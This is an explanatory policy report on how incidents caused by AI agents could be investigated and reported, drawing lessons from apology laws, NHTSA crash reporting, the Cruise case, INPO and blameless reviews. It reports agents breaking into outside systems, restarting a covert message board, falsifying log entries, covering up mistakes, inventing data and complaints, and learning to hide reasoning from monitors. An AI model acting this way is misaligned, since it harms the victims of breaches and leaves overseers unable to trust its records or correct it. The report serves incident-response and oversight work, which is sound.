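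In *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and Kip Viscusi tested whether state apology laws reduce malpractice claims, using eight years of records from an insurer that covered about 90 per cent of US doctors in one specialty. The laws made no substantial difference to the number of claims or the payments for surgeons, but they increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment for doctors who did not regularly perform surgery.

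One explanation is that patients can learn of a mistake from an apology. A surgeon's mistake is often obvious, but a missed diagnosis may not be. Once patients know about the mistake, they can look for other evidence of it, even though the apology itself cannot be presented to the jury.

Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu, however, found in 2011 that apology laws brought quicker settlements and lower payments, especially after severe injuries. They used a public database that covered only cases in which someone had paid. McMichael and colleagues also had data on claims that ended without payment, but only for one specialty and one insurer. Both studies measured the effect of the laws and did not record whether a given doctor had apologised, so a bad result for a law does not show that apologies themselves do harm.

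Michigan's programme offered an investigation, an explanation and money along with the apology, whereas an apology law only protects the person who apologises. If legislators want AI companies to be frank with victims, a rule that only kept apologies out of court would probably disappoint them. OpenAI's conduct also suggests that such a rule is not always necessary. It publicly apologised to Australia while facing a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, and it called that lawsuit "completely without merit".

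### Restarting the system

Hospitals rarely close after a mistake, but an AI company can usually stop an agent while engineers look for the fault. It then has to decide when to start the agent again. Recovery is the seventh of the ten practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). According to the summary in National Law Review, an organisation should take these steps before it resumes:

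- rebuild from verified versions of the model's weights, the program around the model, the machine images and the tool settings
- patch or report every flaw the agent exploited
- check that monitoring, logging, network limits, permission limits and the shutdown mechanism all work
- confirm that the new safeguards would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it
- write down the decision to restart and the remaining risk that the organisation accepts.

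Rebuilding a system from a trusted copy made before the incident is more reliable than searching for every change an agent made. The agent may have changed something nobody has noticed, such as a stored password or a line of code that restores its access. Engineers can check that nobody has altered the copy by comparing the hash of each file with a record held by an outside party.

A replay can take two forms. In the simpler one, engineers run the agent's recorded actions against the new safeguards and see which actions still succeed. For the Philadelphia tip, they would submit the same form in a copy of the test environment and check that the new validation step blocks it. This test is quick and its result is clear, but it covers only those exact actions. An agent blocked by a new safeguard may try another route, as several did in 2026.

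In the other form, engineers run the agent again from just before the breach and watch what it does. Because its behaviour varies, they need many runs. If a fault appears in 3 per cent of runs, the chance that 100 reruns all look clean is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. After 100 clean reruns, engineers can be fairly confident that the fault appears in fewer than 3 per cent of runs, but a company that starts 10,000 runs a day could still see almost 300 breaches daily. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 clean reruns. Few companies will do that for a minor incident, which is one reason to limit what the agent can reach in addition to retraining it.

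OpenAI's restart in July shows why both forms of replay are useful. A day after the company approved the restart, agents set up their message board in the new software store. Replaying the old actions might have shown only that the old route was closed. Running the agents again while monitoring how they used the store would have been more likely to reveal the new behaviour.

A written decision to restart an AI system also gives the next investigator a starting point, provided it records the date, who made it, the known problems and the reasons for accepting them.

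The agencies also recommend "training-safe recovery" for incidents during a model's training. In reinforcement learning, a training program scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If an agent earned a high score by breaking into another system, continuing the training could reinforce that behaviour. Engineers may have to discard the scores from those runs, or return to a copy of the model saved before the behaviour began.

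Punishing the behaviour carries a different risk. If a company lowers the model's score whenever a monitor flags suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to hide that reasoning, as happened in OpenAI's experiment on cheating. Engineers then cannot tell from a drop in alarms whether the misconduct has stopped.

As a precaution, developers can keep some monitors and test scenarios out of training so that the model never learns to satisfy them. If a retrained model does well on the familiar tests and badly on the reserved ones, it has probably only learned to pass the tests it was trained on. Anthropic has said it is changing its training after the Philadelphia case to make further misbehaviour less likely. Outsiders will have more reason to believe the changes worked if the company reports results from scenarios it did not train on.

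### Repair from the victim's side

The TechRadar piece, written by a security executive, criticises the US guidance for serving laboratories and leaving out their victims. None of the victims it lists was training or testing an agent when it was hit. The piece notes that the guidance tells a laboratory to revoke only the credentials it controls, so a victim has to find and cancel any others itself. The victim must also search for what the agent left behind, such as new app permissions, altered code or notes for other agents.

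The criticism is partly unfair. The agencies advise organisations to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including systems it only passed through, and to share timelines and transcripts with those handling the incident there. They also recommend giving outsiders a way to report incidents to the laboratory. An organisation that followed this advice would have treated Services Australia much better than OpenAI did.

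But the author is right that the practices are written from the laboratory's point of view. None of the ten is about apology or compensation, and the recovery steps end when the laboratory's own agents are safe to run. Services Australia needed its own recovery plan, which included closing the flaw, changing passwords and searching its logs. It also needed a better way to receive urgent warnings, because a security inbox that staff check once a day can delay them. TechRadar advises companies to make themselves easy for laboratories to find.

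If the laboratory hands over the sequence of actions, the victim can also replay it against its own alarms to see which should have sounded. Without that sequence, the victim has to trust the laboratory's summary, and the first summary Services Australia received was wrong or incomplete about the credentials.

A commentary in SC Media argues that customers of testing firms should write a related right into their contracts. If a firm discovers months later that it set up a test environment wrongly, the customer could ask whether its own runs used that environment. The firm could answer only if it had kept a record of each configuration. This right would help companies that buy the tests, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The Philadelphia police and Services Australia had no contract covering the tests that reached them, so only a law or regulator could give them a similar right to the parts of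 a transcript that concern their own systems.

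## Automated vehicles, nuclear power and cybersecurity compared with AI

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, has required companies that run self-driving cars in the United States to report serious crashes on a standard form. These companies are in a similar position to AI developers because they build machines that act by themselves and hold the machines' recordings. Nuclear power resembles AI because it has few operators and one company's accident can damage them all. Cybersecurity investigators work with the same kinds of logs and break-ins as people who examine AI agents.

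### Crash reports for automated vehicles

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current crash-reporting rules. It covers automated driving systems, which are meant to do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human watches the road. A crash is reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

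| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| death, hospital treatment, a pedestrian or cyclist struck, or an air bag deployed | within 5 days | within 5 days |
| a vehicle towed away | within 5 days | no report |
| other property damage, generally above $1,000 | by the 15th of the next month | no report |

A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. It can request confidentiality from NHTSA for only three items: the version of the system, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written narrative.

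The five days start when the company has "notice" of a crash, which the order defines broadly enough to include a news story or lawsuit that the company has not verified. Under a similar rule for AI, the deadline would run from the day a victim complained, and the developer could not wait until its engineers agreed that their model was responsible.

The rule still does not require anyone to look for crashes. NHTSA warns in its guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that a manufacturer whose cars automatically send back detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customers' complaints. A company can therefore look safer because it records less. An AI reporting law modelled on the order would also need to require logging.

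Until 2025, companies had one day to report the worst crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that this forced them to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. A 2025 amendment extended the deadline to five days. It also stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes whose only reportable result was a tow-away, which Consumer Reports criticised as a cut in the data regulators need. The longer deadline makes sense for crashes, which are over by the time anyone reports them, but it would be too slow for an AI breach in which stolen passwords still work. In that case, the developer should warn the victim at once and could then take five days to file the regulator's form.

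### The Cruise case

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

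Cruise had video of the whole event. The sequence below comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* and the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023).

| Date in 2023 | What Cruise told regulators |
|---|---|
| 3 October, morning | staff describe the crash to NHTSA without mentioning the dragging; that part of the video fails to play |
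| 3 October, by telephone | an employee tells the California commission that the car stopped immediately on impact |
| 3 October, afternoon | the written report to NHTSA omits the dragging; NHTSA receives the full video the same day |
| 10 days after the crash | a further report to NHTSA still omits it |
| 19 October | the California commission receives the full video, two weeks after requesting it |
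| 24 October | California suspends Cruise's driverless permits; Cruise writes that it "proactively shared information" |

More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings on 3 October, according to findings by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise published. Cruise had planned to play the video, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions. Connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video properly in three meetings, and nobody at Cruise described the dragging aloud.

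Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise had hired, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead them. Cruise later admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The two conclusions do not strictly contradict each other, since the firm relied heavily on Cruise's attempts to show regulators the video and the charge concerned the written report. But someone who read only the firm's findings would have thought better of the company.

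The California commission did not need to settle the question of intent, because under its rules a company can mislead it by leaving out an essential fact, even unintentionally. Each further day of the violation can count as a separate offence. This approach would suit the regulation of AI companies, where outsiders have even less chance of proving what managers intended.

| Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
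|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | suspended its driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 for each of 15 days, as Claims Journal (2024) reported |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million and at least two years of closer oversight |
| US Department of Justice | a $500,000 fine, with prosecution deferred for three years if Cruise met its obligations |

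The fines total about $2.1 million, which was small for a company of this size. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. It took its cars off the road nationwide, and General Motors replaced nearly all of Cruise's managers and laid off nearly a quarter of its almost 4,000 staff, according to Fortune (2024). In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. An AI developer in the United States needs no comparable permit to run its agents, so a regulator has none to suspend.

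Cruise had complete recordings, but it chose what to report about them and left something out. NHTSA discovered the omission because it requested and watched the video. Reviewing the records in an AI case would take much longer. OpenAI's agents left 1.2 million entries on their message board, and a company could hand over all of them without mentioning the important ones. An AI reporting rule should therefore require companies to submit both the original record and a written description of what matters in it, with penalties for those that discover an omission and don't correct it.

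### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. A misleading water-level reading led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was at low power and they recovered. Engineers at the manufacturer wanted to warn other plants, but no clear warning went out. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

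That December, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Members send it reports of their failures, and it circulates the lessons to the others. It also inspects each plant roughly every two years with a team that includes staff from other companies, and gives the plant a confidential rating. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes annual meetings at which INPO's president showed the chief executives one another's ratings.

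Embarrassment alone was not always enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the company's directors that its management had failed, and the chief executive retired early. Rees concludes that INPO's persuasion depended on a regulator that could close plants.

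Plant owners also face financial pressure. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. If an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, US law makes the owners of all the other reactors contribute more than $150 million per reactor. Another accident like Three Mile Island could also turn the public against plants that were not at fault.

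INPO's critics object to its secrecy. In 1984 a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the NRC for copies of INPO reports. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold them, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them. INPO's defenders say that companies would write less frankly for the public, which is probably true. But the secrecy also means that people living near a plant cannot learn that other operators think it badly run, and outsiders cannot judge whether the inspections work. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage at the Davis-Besse plant, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

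An AI version of the nuclear industry's peer inspections would start from a weaker position. Most nuclear companies in 1979 were regional monopolies, so they could help another plant without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and an inspector from a competitor would see trade secrets. The Frontier Model Forum lets developers share information, but it does not inspect them, and no regulator like the NRC backs it. Developers do share some consequences of each other's failures, as when the European Commission questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic, but so far no insurer or law makes one developer pay for another's breach.

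*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) borrows from the NRC instead of INPO. Before releasing a model, a developer would write an argument that the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours. The government could then require every relevant developer to improve its safeguards. This definition would include near misses without needing a list of harms. But the scheme covers only released models, so it would have missed the breaches during tests in 2026, although Ortega accepts that it could extend to internal use.

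### Blameless reviews and the Cyber Safety Review Board

Late on 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, deleted the data on the wrong server while trying to repair a database. Several backup methods turned out not to work, and the company lost about six hours of changes to its database. GitLab published a detailed account that called the engineer "team-member-1" and focused on why the two servers were easy to confuse and why nobody had noticed that the backups were failing.

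In what engineers call a blameless review, or blameless postmortem, the reviewers assume that people acted reasonably on what they knew, and look for the conditions that made the mistake likely. Etsy and Google popularised the practice in the 2010s, mainly for outages, and security teams have adopted it for break-ins. Unlike a just culture, it does not sort honest mistakes from reckless ones, so a company needs a separate process for misconduct.

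In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database, wants AI companies to adopt a blameless culture. Frank accounts of incidents can help plaintiffs, so he suggests that company lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. The risk is that a company keeps a requirement but forgets the reason for it. If the bicycle shops' rules said only "a manager must approve refund claims", someone in IT who had never read about the invented brakes could easily switch the approval step off again.

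Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national database of AI incidents, disagrees about the legal risk. She argues in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that a company which reports incidents and acts on them has evidence that it behaved reasonably. Both may be right, since whether the record helps or hurts a company depends on whether it fixed the fault or ignored it.

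The United States set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to review incidents that affected many organisations. The board was modelled on the NTSB and consisted of government officials and private security experts, but it had no power to compel evidence. Its best-known report, published in April 2024, covered an intrusion in which Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate.

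The inquiry also showed why it matters who holds the records. The State Department discovered the intruders in a detailed log of mailbox access that Microsoft charged extra for, and customers without the log were much less likely to notice them. Microsoft had also published a post giving a probable explanation of how the hackers got the key. It later realised that it had no evidence for this explanation, but corrected the post only after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

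The board could establish this because Microsoft cooperated. The Department of Homeland Security asked Congress to give the board subpoena power, but Congress did not. In January 2025 the incoming Trump administration disbanded the board while it was investigating Chinese break-ins at US telephone companies. The administration could do this without Congress because the board existed under an executive order, whereas abolishing the NTSB would require a new law. An AI investigation board would need similar protection, especially if it might embarrass companies or officials close to the government.

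### Seven fields side by side

| Field | Who makes the record | Who holds it | Who investigates | What is protected | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicles | the car's sensors | the company | the company and NHTSA | three items in each crash report | recall, fines, loss of permits |
| Nuclear power | plant instruments and staff | the plant's owner; INPO holds shared failure reports | INPO and the NRC | INPO's reports and ratings | pressure from peers, higher premiums, closure by the NRC |
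| Cybersecurity | logging software | the victim and its suppliers | the victim, hired firms and, until 2025, the review board | names in blameless reviews; some privileged reports | repairs and non-binding advice; sometimes lawsuits |
| Aviation | flight recorders and air traffic control | the airline, then the NTSB after a crash | the NTSB | pilots' confidential reports and cockpit audio | recommendations, new rules, penalties |
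| Medicine | clinicians and hospital equipment | the hospital | usually the hospital | some apologies and internal safety reviews | explanation, compensation, sometimes prosecution |
| Finance | brokers and exchanges | the firms and a shared database | market regulators | investors' personal details | fines, bans, new trading rules |
| AI agents | the operator's software and the systems agents use | mostly the developer or operator | mostly the developer, sometimes with invited outsiders | trade secrets; little settled protection for reports | voluntary repairs, bad publicity, a few early inquiries |

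Several fields have one body to learn from failures and another to punish them. In nuclear power, INPO leaves plant closures to the NRC. In aviation, NASA reads pilots' reports and the FAA imposes penalties. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reviews nine industries and concludes that systems with both goals are rare because the goals call for opposite designs. AI will probably need two bodies as well. AI agents differ in five ways that affect how much of the rest of each arrangement AI should copy.

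### Thousands of small incidents

No board could give tens of thousands of AI incidents the attention that the NTSB gives a major crash. That volume is a reason to copy NHTSA's short standard forms and monthly batches rather than full crash investigations. NHTSA estimates that all the companies together spend 19,208 hours a year on its crash reports, which is about the work of 11 full-time employees at 1,800 hours each.

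Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Bloomberg Government that a broad duty to report AI incidents would burden companies and yield little useful information. He would require reports only for critical incidents involving specific capabilities. NHTSA's experience partly supports him, since the agency dropped duplicate reports that added little to its investigations. But it learned which reports were useful by collecting more than it needed for four years. An AI regulator could also start with a broad rule and set a date for narrowing it.

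NHTSA does not collect the number of cars or the distance they travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from its reports alone. AI companies could improve on this by reporting their number of runs, which they can usually count, along with their breaches. If one developer reports 30 breaches in a million runs and another reports ten in 50,000, the first has more breaches, but its rate is 3 per 100,000 runs and the second's is 20.

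### One fault in every copy

A month after the San Francisco crash, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, Newsday reported. If a human driver misjudges a collision, other drivers may not have the same flaw, but every car running the same software does, and so does every copy of an AI model.

One incident can reveal a fault that exists in thousands of places, which strengthens the case for using recalls and near-miss reporting for AI. It also strengthens the case for a regulator that collects reports from every company. In July 2026 NHTSA told developers of driverless cars that it had found "a clear pattern" of their vehicles interfering with emergency crews, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). A company looking only at its own cars might have seen only a few incidents that seemed unrelated.

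Penalties aimed at individuals work poorly for AI models. The FAA can ground a careless pilot, but stopping one copy of a model leaves the others running. A developer can update a model on its own servers much faster than a garage can repair 950 cars, but a bad update spreads just as quickly, and the developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

### Rerunning the agent

After a plane crash, investigators can put other pilots in a simulator, but they cannot put the same crew back in the cockpit with no memory of what happened. They can come close to doing this with an AI agent if someone has kept the model and its environment. Preserved evidence is therefore even more valuable with AI than in aviation, which strengthens the case for borrowing strict rules on preserving it.

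Random variation limits what reruns can prove. Suppose investigators suspect that the manager's instruction to close the credit "today" led the bicycle shops' agent to lie. They run the agent 100 times with the instruction and 100 times without it, and it invents a complaint in 12 runs and 4 runs respectively. If the instruction never prevents a lie, it accounts for 8 of the 12:

(12 − 4) / 12 = ⅔

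So there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the instruction caused the original lie, and a one-in-three chance that the agent would have lied anyway. Two in three would pass the usual civil test of "more likely than not", and US courts have used similar reasoning for people who fell ill after exposure to a chemical. The estimate is rough, because if the instruction made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this wide in about one in 20 such experiments.

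The NTSB's practice of voting on a probable cause is therefore a poor model for this kind of finding. Investigators of AI incidents should report how much each factor changed the rate of the behaviour and how many runs they tried.

### An agent that can alter its own record

Unlike Cruise's car, which could not edit its video, AI agents can sometimes edit their logs. About 7 per cent of the transcripts in the Hugging Face inquiry contained falsified entries. According to Mother Jones, in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six further instances of worrying behaviour, in which its models had covered up mistakes, made up data and moved files onto the open internet.

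People falsify records too, and the usual remedy is to ask someone else or make it safer to tell the truth. Confidential reporting by pilots and blameless reviews both assume that people will be more candid when they have less to fear. There is no good reason to expect this of an AI agent, whose account of itself can change with the wording of the question. This weakens the case for applying either practice to the agent, though both remain useful for the engineers who work with it.

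It strengthens the case for borrowing from finance, where the broker and the exchange each report the same trade, and from aviation, where the crew does not control the recordings.

### A developer that owns the evidence

After an airline crash, the airline, the manufacturer and air traffic control each hold part of the evidence and have different interests. Cruise, by contrast, built the driving system, operated the car, stored the video and hired the law firm that examined its conduct. An AI developer can fill all these roles and also supply the model used to read the evidence, as OpenAI did for METR's team.

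An inquiry that a company pays for can still be useful. Quinn Emanuel harshly criticized Cruise's leadership, and a dozen people, including the chief executive, left the company after the crash. But Cruise chose the firm, and the Cyber Safety Review Board likewise depended on what Microsoft agreed to provide. This control by companies is a reason to give investigators powers to demand records, like those of NHTSA and the NTSB, and a reason against copying INPO or the review board without a regulator behind them.

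Reports from other people are a further check. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites a study of aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife, which estimated that 91 per cent of those involving commercial aircraft were reported to the FAA. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten other systems contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added information to another 7 per cent. Website owners and testing firms could similarly report incidents involving AI agents. In July, a regulator with Hugging Face's logs and the power to make every large developer search its runs might have traced the attack to OpenAI's agents sooner.
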